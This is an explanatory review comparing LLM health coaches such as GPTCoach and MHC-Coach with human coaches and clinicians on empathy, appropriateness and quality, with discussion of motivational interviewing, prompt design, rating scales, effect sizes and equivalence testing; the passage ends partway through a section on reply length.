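# Health coaching by GPT and other language models, compared with human coaches on empathy and appropriateness

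## Health coaching, LLM coaches and how the two are compared

Health coaching is a structured conversation in which a trained person helps a client choose and pursue their own health goals, such as walking more, sleeping better or quitting smoking. Coaching is effective but expensive, and many people have no access to a coach. A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's GPT series of LLMs. Since ChatGPT was released in late 2022, people have used LLMs for the kind of help a coach gives, and developers have built LLM coaches, which are health coaching systems that use an LLM to write their messages. Researchers have started to compare these messages with those written by human coaches, mostly on empathy, how well they suit the client's situation and overall quality.

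### What a coach does in a session

*GPTCoach* (Jörke, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) describes the opening session of Active Choices, a physical activity coaching programme from Stanford University. The coach explains the programme, then asks what exercise the client has done before, what got in the way, whether any illness or injury is relevant, and why the client wants to change. They then set a specific goal that covers the type of activity and how often, how hard and for how long the client will do it. The coach gives advice last, and only if it is appropriate and the client agrees to hear it. Shorter follow-up contacts come every few weeks for six months or more.

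Health coaching has a different purpose from a doctor's answer to a medical question. When someone asks a doctor whether it is safe to run on a sore knee, the answer succeeds if it gives them correct information. But an accurate, clear and kind reply can still be poor coaching for someone who has known for ten years that they should exercise and doesn't, because they already have the information.

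Jörke and colleagues heard much the same from the 12 health professionals they interviewed, among them health coaches, personal trainers and a physical therapist. All 12 described their work as facilitating rather than prescribing. One spoke of sitting in the passenger seat while the client drives, and another said, "We're not advice givers." They did teach, but they wanted to know the client's circumstances first. One gave the example of a patient whose doctor has ordered more exercise, where a coach who suggests swimming is assuming that the patient has a pool to go to.

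The line between coaching and psychotherapy is harder to draw. Potel and Kumashiro (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Personal Coach*, treat coaching as a non-clinical activity aimed at goals, which usually requires less interpersonal training than professions that diagnose and treat disorders. They note that psychologists have no agreed definition of coaching, and use a loose working test in which a system coaches if it goes beyond factual answers and supports at least one function such as clarifying goals, reflection, feedback, planning, motivation or behaviour change. In practice, clients often cross the line. Jörke and colleagues also interviewed 10 people who might use a coach, and when asked about barriers to exercise, several brought up traumatic experiences and insecurities. One new mother, a former competitive skater, said she felt she was missing half of herself.

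### Motivational interviewing

Many coaching programmes take their technique from motivational interviewing (MI), a counselling style that draws out the client's own reasons for change instead of giving instructions. The psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick, who developed MI, divide it into four stages. In engaging, the coach builds a working relationship with the client. In focusing, the two agree on what to change. In evoking, the central stage, the coach gets the client to voice reasons for the change. In planning, they choose concrete steps once the client is ready. The stages overlap, and the coach returns to evoking if the client lacks the motivation to follow a plan.

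The coach uses four basic tools. Open questions invite more than a yes or no. Affirmations name a client's strength or effort. Reflections return the client's meaning as a statement, either repeating it (a simple reflection) or adding an inference (a complex reflection). Summaries bring together what the client has said so far.

Suppose a client says that she used to love swimming but has no energy left by the time the children are asleep. An MI coach would more likely respond with a reflection than recommend a morning class. The reflection could be simple ("evenings leave you exhausted") or complex ("swimming was something of your own, and you miss it"). Her remark about loving to swim is the beginning of change talk, which is anything a client says in favour of changing, while her remark about the evenings is sustain talk, the opposite. The coach follows up the change talk by asking what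 she loved about swimming, so that she makes the case for it herself. The method assumes that people act more readily on reasons they have given themselves than on reasons they get from someone else.

An LLM without special instructions tends to recommend the morning class. Jörke and colleagues attribute this to training, because developers tune models to follow instructions and answer well in a single turn, which favours solutions over questions. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey Jörke co-wrote, makes a related point about design. A developer who feeds client data to a model and asks for a personalised plan assumes that clients always want advice, that more information leads to better results, and that the main obstacle is the accuracy of the advice. The professionals in the interviews would have disputed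 all three assumptions.

### How developers build an LLM coach

Most of the engineering in an LLM coach goes into correcting this default. GPTCoach, which Jörke and colleagues built on GPT-4 to run the opening session of Active Choices, has most of the usual components.

An LLM coach starts with a system prompt, a text that the model receives before any message from the client. The prompt sets the model's role, tone and limits. When GPTCoach relied on a prompt alone, the conversation strayed from the structure of the session and GPT-4 kept giving unsolicited advice.

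Developers can also add retrieval, in which the system searches a store of trusted documents for passages relevant to the client's message and adds them to the prompt for the model to draw on. GPTCoach had no retrieval. Twice it justified a statement by citing the Center for Disease Control or the American College of Sports Medicine, although its prompts contained nothing from either. Both statements were correct, but the model could cite a reputable organization for a false statement in the same way.

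Models like GPT-4 do not read raw sensor output, so data from a phone or watch must first be converted into text. GPTCoach collected three months of each person's records from Apple's health database and gave the model two functions to call. Both returned a written summary of a chosen measure over a day, week or month, and one also drew the client a chart. A sample output gives 22,728 steps for one day and 2,528 for the next. The figures do not show whether the client was resting on the second day or had left the watch on its charger. Several coaches in the interviews cited this sort of missing context as a reason to be cautious with data.

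Memory is simple within one conversation because the system sends the model everything said so far with each new message. Remembering across weeks is harder because the system has to store what matters, such as a bad shoulder, and put it back into the prompt at the right moment. GPTCoach kept conversation histories in a database, but its study covered a single session, so it did not test memory across sessions.

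A chain of prompts, in which the system calls the model several times before the client sees a reply, did the most to change GPTCoach's behaviour. One call checks whether the current topic, such as past experience, barriers, motivation or goal setting, is finished, and moves to the next if it is. Another selects one of 11 MI techniques, such as a question, a reflection or an affirmation, and a further call drafts a reply using that technique. A last check determines whether the client's data would improve the draft. In one example, a client says he would like to swim and jog again and maybe train for a marathon. The system moves from motivation to goal setting, selects a question as the technique, and drafts a reply about a nearer goal. It then identifies step counts as relevant, fetches them, and rewrites the reply around his average of roughly 8,500 steps.

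To see what the chain added, Jörke and colleagues took the openings of the 16 conversations from their user study and continued each in 10 ways, using simulated client messages about different barriers to exercise. GPTCoach and plain GPT-4 then replied to all 160 conversations. Both used the same underlying model, without retraining, and the same system prompt, but plain GPT-4 did not have the chain. An experienced coder labelled the replies without knowing which system had written them. GPTCoach gave advice or tried to persuade without permission in 8.1% of its replies, compared with 43.1% for plain GPT-4. It asked a question in 98.1% of its replies, compared with 20.0% for plain GPT-4.

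### What the GPTCoach study found

Sixteen people then used GPTCoach for an hour each while a researcher watched. Afterwards they rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average ratings were 4.8 for feeling supported, 4.8 for feeling comfortable sharing concerns, 4.6 for personalised advice and 4.5 for empathy. They were lower for relevant use of data (3.9) and new insights (3.7). One participant felt safer with the chatbot than with a person because it had no gender or body shape to compare oneself with. Another, who had given up on a human health coach, found the chatbot's advice more specific than the coach's. Participants also complained that it asked too many questions in quick succession and gave too much affirmation, and some found its plan too vague for the amount they had disclosed.

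These ratings are encouraging, but they provide little evidence about whether the chatbot matches a human coach. The study included no human coach. All participants knew they were talking to a chatbot, some came through personal connections, and 15 of the 16 already wanted to be more active.

The trained coders hired by the team to label every reply by MI technique were less positive. They classed 93% of GPTCoach's behaviour as consistent with MI or neutral, but a third of that 93% was neutral, meaning it gave information. Questions made up 32.9% of all labels and reflections only 4.2%, or about one reflection for every eight questions. GPTCoach's messages were also two to three times as long as the client's, although in MI the client should do most of the talking. One coder compared its scores to those of counsellors in training, who know the basics but have not mastered the method. The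 team later put the same coach inside a phone app, Bloom, and ran a four-week field study.

### What research on prompts has found

GPTCoach is one design, tested on one model. *Prompt design in large language model health coaching chatbots* (Incze, Khademioore and colleagues, 2026) reviews peer-reviewed studies, published up to October 2025, of how developers instruct such systems. The review includes 12 studies from 2,092 screened records. Nine used GPT models, mainly GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Seven dealt with mental health support and only one with physical activity alone, so much of what is called health coaching in this literature is closer to counselling. Seven of the 12 were simulations with no real users. Ten measured output quality, four looked at safety, and one measured whether anyone's health improved.

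More specific prompts usually produced better replies. GPT-4 got better at therapeutic tasks, especially goal setting, when Filienko and colleagues (2025) showed it sample dialogues that clinicians had selected. Instructions to reason step by step improved some aspects of empathy but did not consistently improve symptom assessment or goal setting. The effect of the role given in the prompt was less predictable. Campos and colleagues (2025) found that answers were mostly closer to clinical guidelines when prompts were phrased as if by a health professional rather than a patient, but the patient's phrasing did better in nutrition. When Grabb and colleagues (2023) told GPT-4 to be a non-traditional wellness coach with extreme and creative ideas, it suggested skydiving to a user with a history of depression.

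Two Brazilian studies of medication instructions show that better replies were not always safer. De Jesus and colleagues (2025) had a small model, Llama 3.1, retrieve patient leaflets, and the share of instructions that could lead someone to take a medicine wrongly fell from 37.3% to 16.9%. Reis and colleagues (2024), working with GPT-4 and Llama 3, instead wrote a more detailed prompt with explicit warnings against bias. The share of fully adequate instructions rose from 6.7% to 17.3%, but the share that could lead to misuse also rose, from 24.0% to 31.7%. Scoring only quality would have missed this second increase.

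The one study with health outcomes, by Huang and colleagues (2025), gave 202 people either unmodified GPT-4o or one of three versions with engineered prompts. Depression, anxiety and loneliness fell in all three engineered groups but did not change significantly in the unmodified GPT-4o group. A week later, only the improvement in anxiety remained. The versions also differed in other features, so the improvements cannot be attributed to the prompts alone.

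A result such as "ChatGPT was as good as a coach" holds for one model under one set of instructions, so it is hard to interpret without the prompt. Readers often cannot find out what the instructions were. Incze and colleagues cite a review by Huo and colleagues (2025) of 137 studies of health advice from chatbots. In 136 of the studies, the researchers did not report how they had developed their prompts, and in 44 they did not share the prompts in full.

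### Coaches on the market in late 2026

Commercial health coaches run on newer models than those in most of the studies. Google took its Health Coach out of preview on 19 May 2026. It uses Gemini, Google's family of LLMs, costs $9.99 a month, and opens with a conversation about the user's goals, routine, equipment and injuries. It can draw on fitness and sleep data, nutrition and cycle logs, local weather and, in the United States, medical records. Google's announcement lists safety, helpfulness, accuracy, relevance and personalisation as criteria for evaluating the coach, but not empathy, and does not compare it with human coaches. McNeal (2026), in *Google Health app 5.12 update revamps glucose, blood pressure, and resilience tracking*, reported a further update to the coach in November. OpenAI presented a health section inside ChatGPT in January, in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026),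 and began opening it to adults in the United States in July. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people a week bring health and wellness questions to ChatGPT, and lists building healthier habits among their reasons. Apple is moving into the same market. Christoffel (2026), in *iOS 27.2 introduces Apple Health app overhaul, here’s what’s new*, found a new Health app in a September test release, and MobileSyrup's *Apple redesigns Health app with Siri AI at its core* (2026) describes an app that adapts to the user's health metrics. Smaller companies were selling LLM coaches earlier. Jörke and colleagues named WHOOP and ONVY as sellers in 2025, and judged that such products mostly answered questions or interpreted data and did little to draw the client out.

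### What "empathy" and "appropriateness" mean here

Empathy can mean at least three things in these comparisons. With felt empathy, the coach understands the client's situation and is moved by it. Expressed empathy is the wording in a message that signals understanding and concern, whether a person or a model wrote it. Perceived empathy is how empathic a reader or client judges the message or the coach to be.

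Felt, expressed and perceived empathy can easily differ. A tired coach may feel a great deal for a client but send two curt lines. A form letter may say that this must have been difficult, though nobody felt anything. That phrase is the sample line for Support, one of GPTCoach's 11 techniques, so the system could produce expressed empathy as a set technique. Two readers may also judge the same sentence differently because one of them believes a machine wrote it. The 4.5 that participants gave GPTCoach measures perceived empathy. Dong and colleagues (2025), in one of the studies that Incze and colleagues reviewed, scored the text of GPT-4's replies with machine-learning methods, which comes closer to measuring expressed empathy. No rating of a message measures felt empathy, so a study can find parity on expressed and perceived empathy without showing whether either coach felt any.

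Appropriateness also has parts that need separate scores. Fit to the client is whether the advice suits the person's body, schedule, money and wishes, and the swimming pool example fails on this. Fit to the method is whether the reply is good coaching. A sound exercise plan fails on this if the coach offers it in the third minute of an MI session. Safety is whether the reply could do harm. Akrimi and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for exercise plans for people with type 2 diabetes and found that more detailed prompts brought the plans somewhat closer to guidelines, but safety gaps remained for patients who also had other illnesses. A single score for appropriateness would combine all three parts, and a rater who likes practical advice may give a high score to a reply that an MI trainer would reject.

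### How researchers score a comparison

Most comparisons use a Likert scale, a rating scale that usually runs from 1 to 5. It measures the quality of each response as well as the gap between them, but the maximum score limits how large that gap can be. If a chatbot averages 4.8 out of 5 for support, a far better human coach can beat it by no more than 0.2. The alternative is to show raters two responses and ask which is better. This picks up small differences that a five-point scale would miss, but it can't show whether both responses were poor. With either method, the better studies use blinded rating, in which raters aren't told whether a person or a machine wrote the response.

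Raters also have to agree with one another to some extent, or their average means little. Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which different raters give the same response the same score. A common measure is the intraclass correlation, which runs from about 0, where the scores reflect only the raters' differences and noise, to 1, where they reflect only differences between the responses. The coders of the GPTCoach transcripts averaged 0.79, which is high, but the values for individual categories ran from 0.44 to 0.98, so a high average can include a category on which trained coders barely agree.

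Researchers measure the gap between two average scores with the effect size, d, which is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of the scores. Incze and colleagues report two results with very different effect sizes. Huang and colleagues used a better prompt to raise experts' average rating of response quality from 8.72 to 14.67, a d of 1.06. Dong and colleagues raised empathy scores with a d of 0.20. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, a response drawn at random from the better set beats one from the other set about 77% of the time when d is 1.06, but only 56% of the time when d is 0.20, close to the 50% expected if there were no difference. Both results were statistically significant at the same strict level, meaning that a gap so large would arise less than one time in a thousand if the prompts made no difference. Dong and colleagues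 had 1,053 dialogues, enough for even a slight difference to be statistically significant.

The reverse mistake matters more for claims of parity. Many papers report "no significant difference" between a model and a human, and readers take this to mean that the two are equally good, when it may only mean that the study was small. For example, raters might score 20 responses from human coaches and 20 from an LLM coach on a five-point empathy scale. Suppose the humans average 4.0 and the LLM 3.9, with a standard deviation of 0.8 in both groups. This gap is far from significant, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of true gaps that fit the data reasonably well, runs from the LLM being 0.61 points worse to its being 0.41 points better. A deficit of 0.61 points is about three quarters of a standard deviation, which a client might well notice. If the LLM really were half a point worse, a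 study of this size would miss it about half the time. Adding raters would not solve the problem, because 400 scores from ten raters would still cover only 40 responses.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researchers first decide how large a gap would be too small to matter, say 0.3 points, and claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies within 0.3 of zero. (The usual version of the test uses a slightly narrower 90% interval, which gives the same verdicts below.) In a non-inferiority test, they only need to rule out that the LLM is worse by more than 0.3, and it can be better by any amount. Here is the same gap of 0.1 points in studies of different sizes.

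| Responses from each coach | 95% interval for the gap (LLM minus human) | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 0.3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.61 to +0.41 | No | Not shown |
| 400 | −0.21 to +0.01 | No | Yes |
| 1,000 | −0.17 to −0.03 | Yes | Yes |

The small study and the middle one would both report "no significant difference", but only the middle one gives any reason to believe in parity. In the largest study, the LLM is both significantly worse than the human coaches and equivalent to them, because the gap is real but smaller than 0.3, the smallest difference the researchers had said would matter. A finding of equivalence therefore depends on the margin chosen. Researchers have to set it before they see the data and justify it by what matters to clients, because with a margin of a full point, even the study with 20 responses a side would have "shown" equivalence.

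## The case that LLM coaches match human coaches

People who think LLM coaches already match human coaches usually cite blinded ratings rather than equivalence tests. Readers who don't know who wrote a reply usually rate a language model's reply as highly as a professional's, and often higher. Researchers have found this when the professionals were doctors, nurses, therapists or health coaches, and when the raters were patients, clinicians or members of the public. The claim covers expressed and perceived empathy and the quality of the advice. It doesn't require that a model feel anything for the client, because a client who receives a text message can judge only the text.

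The case also rests on supply. Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing health coaching*, expect LLMs to make coaching easier to reach and to scale, and anticipate automated coaches that are available around the clock. Lee, Suh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic*, add that human empathy is scarce because it takes effort and people often can't give as much as they would like. For a client who would otherwise have no coach, an LLM coach slightly worse than a human one would still be worth having. This is a good argument for using LLM coaches, but it doesn't show that they match human coaches, and the evidence for that has to come from the ratings.

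### Sleep questions answered by coaches and by Llama 2

Ong and colleagues compared a model directly with health coaches. They took 100 questions about sleep that clients had asked their coaches in a pilot trial, each with the coach's reply, and put the same questions to a system that combined retrieval with Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They used the version with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny by the standards of commercial models. The only GPT model in the study was GPT-4, which served as one of the raters.

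Ten of the 100 pairs were used to check agreement among the human raters, which was moderate to high. Experts, lay users and GPT-4 evaluated the other 90. Each group first scored single replies from 1 to 5 on accuracy, readability, helpfulness, empathy and likelihood of harm, then chose the better of the two replies to a question. After the team removed incomplete data, 178 single-reply evaluations and 83 pairs remained.

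Neither the experts' scores nor GPT-4's showed a clear difference between the coaches and the model on any of the five criteria. Lay users found the model's replies significantly more helpful. When raters had to choose, they picked the model's reply 155 times out of 249 (62%), and all three groups favored it. Longer replies tended to score higher for accuracy and empathy and lower for readability.

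The 62% preference for the model is based on 249 choices, made by three groups that each judged the same 83 pairs. If the groups' choices had been independent, the 95% interval would run from 56% to 68%. If the groups had always agreed, there would effectively be only 83 observations, and the interval would widen to between 52% and 73%. Both intervals are above 50%, though the second only just. GPT-4 was one of the three groups, so it made a third of the choices. Since each group preferred the model in a majority of its choices, the two human groups' combined preference for it must be between 51% and 68%.

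The experts' ratings are harder to use because the study was small. If the 178 evaluations covered 89 replies from each side, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points as in the earlier examples, the confidence interval for the gap would extend about 0.24 points either way. The study could then show equivalence within 0.3 points only if the two averages were within about 0.06 points of each other. But it would almost certainly have detected a half-point deficit, and the experts' scores showed none. This is decent evidence against a large gap in the quality of single answers about sleep, even with a small model.

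Language models are also well suited to answering such questions. Their tendency to give advice, which Jörke and colleagues had to engineer out of GPT-4, does little harm when the client wants an answer.

### Messages that encourage people to exercise

A larger comparison comes from My Heart Counts, a smartphone study of heart health launched in 2015. In an earlier trial on the app, personalised text messages had raised daily step counts, but human experts had to write every message in advance. Mantena, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models in Behavioral Psychology for Scalable Physical Activity Coaching*, tried to automate this writing. They fine-tuned Llama 3, a later Meta model with 70 billion parameters, by continuing its training on material they chose. The most important material was a set of 3,268 motivational messages by 25 fitness coaches, behavioural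 coaches and health psychology researchers. Each message was meant for one stage of the transtheoretical model, a theory that sorts people by readiness to change, from precontemplation (not yet thinking about it) to maintenance (keeping up an established habit).

The fine-tuning made the messages more specific. For someone in the contemplation stage, who has begun to think about exercising, the original Llama 3 wrote a general line about adding exercise to a daily routine. The fine-tuned version, MHC-Coach, suggested ten-minute daily walks and ended with "Start Monday!"

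The team then asked users of the app to choose between messages from MHC-Coach and messages by the human experts, and 632 people completed the survey. Of these, 85.4% preferred the model's general messages, and 68.0% preferred its messages matched to their own stage. The preference for stage-matched messages ranged from 64.5% in the maintenance stage to 80.3% in the action stage. Two behavioural scientists, who did not know which messages came from the model, rated its messages higher than the experts' for likely effectiveness (4.4 against 2.8 out of 5) and fit to the stage (4.1 against 3.5).

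These percentages count people, so they can't be compared directly with the 62% of choices in the sleep study. A participant who picked the model's message in three pairs out of five counts the same as one who picked it in all five, so a mild preference shared by many people would look like a strong one. The survey also used few messages, with each participant seeing five general pairs and either three or five stage-matched pairs (the paper gives both numbers). With 632 readers, the study measures opinion of those messages precisely, but it is much weaker evidence about the next message the model would write. About 1% of the 62,616 people invited by email completed the survey, and half of those were in the maintenance stage, when people least need a coach.

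The raters may also have rewarded messages that a trained coach would avoid. A coach trained in motivational interviewing would probably not say "Start Monday!" to someone who has only begun to think about exercise. MHC-Coach wrote single messages rather than holding conversations, so the study supports parity, and perhaps better than parity, in writing the short prompts that coaching apps send. The case is strengthened by the fact that the human messages in the survey came from the same collection as the training data, so readers preferred the model's writing to the kind of writing it had learned from.

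Researchers have run similar comparisons for weight-loss messages and, in *Evaluation of AI-generated versus registered dietitian-authored nutrition responses*, for dietitians' answers. Both coaching comparisons above used Llama models, but *Uncertainty-aware federated temporal learning with explainable LLM-based coaching* (2026) cites a 16-week case study in which GPT-4, acting as a fitness coach, performed about as well as human experts on personalisation and safety.

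### The precedent from medicine

The best-known comparison is older and tested answers to patient questions rather than coaching. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) randomly drew 195 questions from a public forum where doctors had answered strangers. They put the same questions to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, and had health professionals rate both sets of replies blind.

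The chatbot won easily. As Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026) recount in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, the raters judged 45.1% of its replies empathetic, against 4.6% of the physicians' replies, and preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6% of evaluations. They also called 78.5% of its replies good or very good in quality, against 22.1%. These were professionals' judgements, although Sorin, Brin and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models and Empathy*, write at one point that patients made the choice. (A table in the same review has it right.)

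Later studies have found the same. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* (2025) repeated the comparison with a large online sample. Participants rated the chatbot's replies higher for empathy and quality, and also liked and trusted them more. Richter and colleagues describe a German study by Armbruster and colleagues (2024), in which 64 patients rated replies to 100 real questions. GPT-4 averaged 4.18 out of 5 for empathy, compared with 2.70 for physicians. Physicians who rated the replies also found GPT-4's more empathetic, and scored them higher for correctness, at 4.51 to 3.55. The correctness scores suggest that raters were not simply rewarding poor advice for being kindly worded.

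A sceptic could object that doctors on a forum are volunteers trying to inform people, so their bluntness proves little. To address this, Lee and colleagues asked a research assistant trained in psychology to answer 15 online posts about parenting, relationships and work in the way that would best help the person feel better. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2 and Mistral answered the same posts, and all replies had to be between 100 and 150 words. The 193 raters could not see who had written each reply, and they still rated the models' replies as more empathic. One research assistant is a small sample of human writers. The team limited the number of replies because good ones took so long to write by hand, which lends some support to the point about supply.

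In *Empathy on Demand*, Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand (2026) compared GPT-4o with licensed mental health professionals and laypeople. They collected replies to people who had received abusive messages online and asked 431 participants to rate a sample of the replies. Participants rated GPT-4o's replies higher than the professionals' for taking the person's perspective (d = 0.53) and validating their feelings (d = 0.80). GPT-4o's lead was largest on action orientation, the degree to which a reply encourages the person to act. Such encouragement may be welcome after harassment, but it is not obviously a virtue in a coach, because the client may not be ready to act.

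### What the pooled results add

Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, reviewed 15 studies from 2023 and 2024 that compared the empathy of chatbots' and health professionals' replies to real patients' questions. At least one chatbot scored significantly higher in 13 of the studies, while doctors scored significantly higher in the other two, both in dermatology. The team could pool results from 13 of the 15 studies, including one of the dermatology studies, and all the pooled studies tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. On average, the chatbots scored 0.87 standard deviations higher than the professionals, with a 95% interval from 0.54 to 1.20. At that effect size, a randomly chosen chatbot reply would score higher on empathy than a randomly chosen professional's reply about 73% of the time.

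The table gives the gap in each study, in standard deviations. Positive numbers favour the model.

| Subject of the messages | Human writers | Model | Gap in empathy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient complaints | Patient relations officers | GPT-4 | 2.08 (1.27 to 2.88) |
| Health questions on social media | Physicians | GPT-3.5 | 1.91 (1.67 to 2.15) |
| General questions on a website | Physicians | GPT-4 | 1.44 (1.13 to 1.76) |
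| Laboratory results | Physicians | GPT-4 | 1.44 (1.12 to 1.75) |
| Thyroid conditions | Surgeons | GPT-4 | 1.42 (0.85 to 1.99) |
| Mental health | Mental health professionals | GPT-4 | 0.97 (0.73 to 1.21) |
| Breast reconstruction | Plastic surgeons and other providers | GPT-4 | 0.83 (−0.09 to 1.75) |
| Autism | Physicians | GPT-4 | 0.80 (0.62 to 0.99) |
| Outpatient reception | Nurses | GPT-3.5, with human supervision | 0.79 (0.70 to 0.87) |
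| Internal medicine | Physicians, nurses and frontline staff | GPT-4 | 0.48 (0.16 to 0.80) |
| Lupus | Rheumatologists | GPT-4 | 0.23 (−0.06 to 0.51) |
| Multiple sclerosis | Neurologists | GPT-3.5 | 0.15 (0.07 to 0.23) |
| Skin conditions | Dermatologists | GPT-3.5 | −0.99 (−1.52 to −0.46) |

Twelve of the 13 gaps favour the model, which is hard to attribute to chance, but the size of the advantage is much less certain. Chance explains only about 3% of the variation between the studies, and the rest comes from real differences in the questions, the human writers, the raters or the models. The nine GPT-4 studies average 1.03 standard deviations, but they vary so much that a similar tenth study could plausibly find anything from no difference to a gap of about 2.1. None of the human writers was a health coach. The table supports predicting with some confidence that GPT-4 would also be rated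 above coaches, but the 0.87 is not a reliable estimate of how far above.

The multiple sclerosis study by Maida and colleagues (2024) deserves particular attention because it was the only one of the 15 to use a validated empathy questionnaire, a ten-item scale already tested in consultations. The other 14 used their own measures, most often a single question with a five-point answer. In the Maida study, 1,133 people with multiple sclerosis rated the replies. It found the smallest lead of any study that favoured the chatbot, equivalent to the chatbot's reply scoring higher than the neurologist's about 54% of the time. Careful measurement may shrink the effect. However, the study covered only four patient emails, so the lead may have been small because the neurologists who answered them wrote well.

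Howcroft and colleagues rated the risk of bias as moderate in nine studies and serious in six. Seven studies used hand-picked questions, and four took theirs from Reddit, where people who post health questions may be desperate or unable to see a doctor soon. In two studies, a human expert checked the model's replies and blocked unsafe ones, so the scores don't measure the chatbot alone. None of the raters in the 15 studies had asked the question or received the reply themselves, though some were patients with the same condition.

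The newer review largely repeats the evidence in the earlier one. Six of its ten studies also appear there, including three of the four that Richter and colleagues pooled to find a lead of 1.02 standard deviations for the models, with an interval from 0.44 to 1.60. They used no formal tool to assess bias, and their average is difficult to reproduce. For the three shared studies, Howcroft and colleagues calculated leads of 1.44, 0.80 and 0.15, and the fourth study found practically no difference (3.98 against 3.95 on a five-point scale). A plain average of the four leads is about 0.6. The two teams may have extracted different ratings from the same papers, but the lower figures are more fully documented.

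Some results favour physicians. In the autism study, by He and colleagues (2024), raters found ChatGPT the most empathic but chose the physicians' replies most often, in 46.9% of cases against 34.9% for ChatGPT, with a Chinese model third. They also rated the physicians' replies as slightly more useful. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025), physicians outperformed ChatGPT in counselling about medicines. Both results are compatible with the claim that models are usually as good as humans. They suggest that models do best with general questions and worse where an answer depends on specialist experience. If so, everyday coaching questions about sleep or walking should suit them.

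### What the age of the tested models implies

Most of these results come from models that developers have since replaced. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 date from 2022 or 2023, and Llama 3 and GPT-4o from 2024. The models in use in December 2026 are far more capable, so supporters of parity can fairly argue that the published comparisons understate their case. If a model with 7 billion parameters could perform about as well as sleep coaches, poor command of language is unlikely to hold back a current one. Capability clearly matters among the smallest models. When Lee and colleagues tried out 20 models before their study, those with fewer than 7 billion parameters often ignored instructions or got stuck repeating a phrase. Because newer models are so much more capable, the finding that dermatologists outperformed GPT-3.5 is also weak evidence against them.

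The pooled studies don't establish that each new model is a better coach than the last. GPT-3.5 led the professionals by 0.51 and GPT-4 by 1.03, but Howcroft and colleagues found that the difference between the two models could easily be chance (p = 0.16). Even a significant difference would have been hard to attribute to the model, because the two models answered different questions and were compared with different professionals.

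More recent comparisons are mixed. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (2026) tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on health questions from Reddit. Assessors rated both models above the physicians' replies in nine of ten areas, including empathy. More than 90% of ratings were favourable in nine areas for Gemini but only seven for GPT-5, and empathy was one of the three areas where GPT-5 fell short. GPT-5 was released later in 2025 than Gemini, so a newer model can seem less empathic to readers than an older one.

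Progress can also be uneven across the skills a coach needs. *MentalHospital* (2026) tested 12 LLMs, 8 human experts and 14 medical trainees in simulated psychiatric consultations. The best models scored higher than the experts for expressed empathy (2.16 against 1.22) and for the appropriateness of treatment (3.48 against 2.96). The experts were better at interviewing (4.25 against 3.72), and they scored 37 percentage points higher than the strongest medical model on objective measures of clinical competence. Much of the gap in clinical competence is irrelevant to coaching because coaches do not diagnose, but the interviewing gap matters because an opening coaching session is mostly an interview.

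Instructions also affect how a model coaches, as the contrast between GPTCoach and plain GPT-4 showed. If a developer replaces the model in an LLM coach but keeps the prompts, the new model may follow them differently. It may be better at motivational interviewing, or it may write longer and more confident advice. The developer can find out only by testing the whole system, including its prompts, retrieval and memory.

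Such tests are currently difficult to compare. *Evaluation Strategies for Large Language Model-Based Models in Exercise and Health Coaching* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's methods as fragmented and without a standard framework. Rerunning an old comparison would be an easy way to start. If Ong and colleagues put their clients' questions to a current model and kept the coaches' replies and the scoring criteria the same, the change in scores would show how much newer models have improved, at least for single answers about sleep.

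## The objection that the comparisons favour the machine

The case for parity rests on scores for written replies, and those scores depend on how researchers set up the comparison as well as on who writes better. A critic can argue that the setup has usually favoured the model. The model wrote its replies for the test and could write at length, sometimes after a prompt that asked for warmth. The human replies usually came from elsewhere, such as a forum where doctors answer strangers or a hospital's complaints office, and their writers did not know that anyone would score them for empathy. In some studies one professional represented a whole profession, and in one study, one group of people rated the human replies and another rated the model's.

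Averaging 13 studies tends to cancel out random errors, but not a bias that points the same way in most of them. Howcroft and colleagues found that models led in 12 of 13 comparisons. That would happen if models really wrote more empathic replies, but also if most of the studies had put the human writers at the same disadvantage. Telling these explanations apart requires checking how each disadvantage affects the scores and what happens when researchers remove it.

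### Longer replies

The largest gap in Howcroft and colleagues' table came from replies to hospital complaints. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Patient Complaint Resolution*, Yong, Tung and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 answer 19 complaint emails that patient relations officers at a Singapore hospital had already answered. The 188 raters, most of them healthcare workers, scored both replies from 1 to 10 without knowing which was which. The median empathy score was 8 for GPT-4 and 4 for the officers. But GPT-4's replies averaged 238 words and the officers' only 76. The team had tried to keep GPT-4 brief by limiting it to 250 words, or 350 for complex cases, though even the lower limit was more than three times the officers' average.

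Across all the replies, each extra word was associated with 0.019 more points for empathy. GPT-4's replies were 162 words longer on average, which would account for about 3 points of the 4-point gap. But this calculation overstates the effect of length. Nearly all the long replies were GPT-4's, so a regression on all 38 replies counts GPT-4's other strengths as effects of length. When Yong and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, the officers' longer replies scored higher than their shorter ones, but length made no detectable difference to GPT-4's scores. In another analysis, which separated length from authorship, length accounted for 0.77 points of the gap in overall quality, where the medians were 8 and 5. One officer's 195-word reply scored better than the other officers' replies but worse than six GPT-4 replies of similar length.

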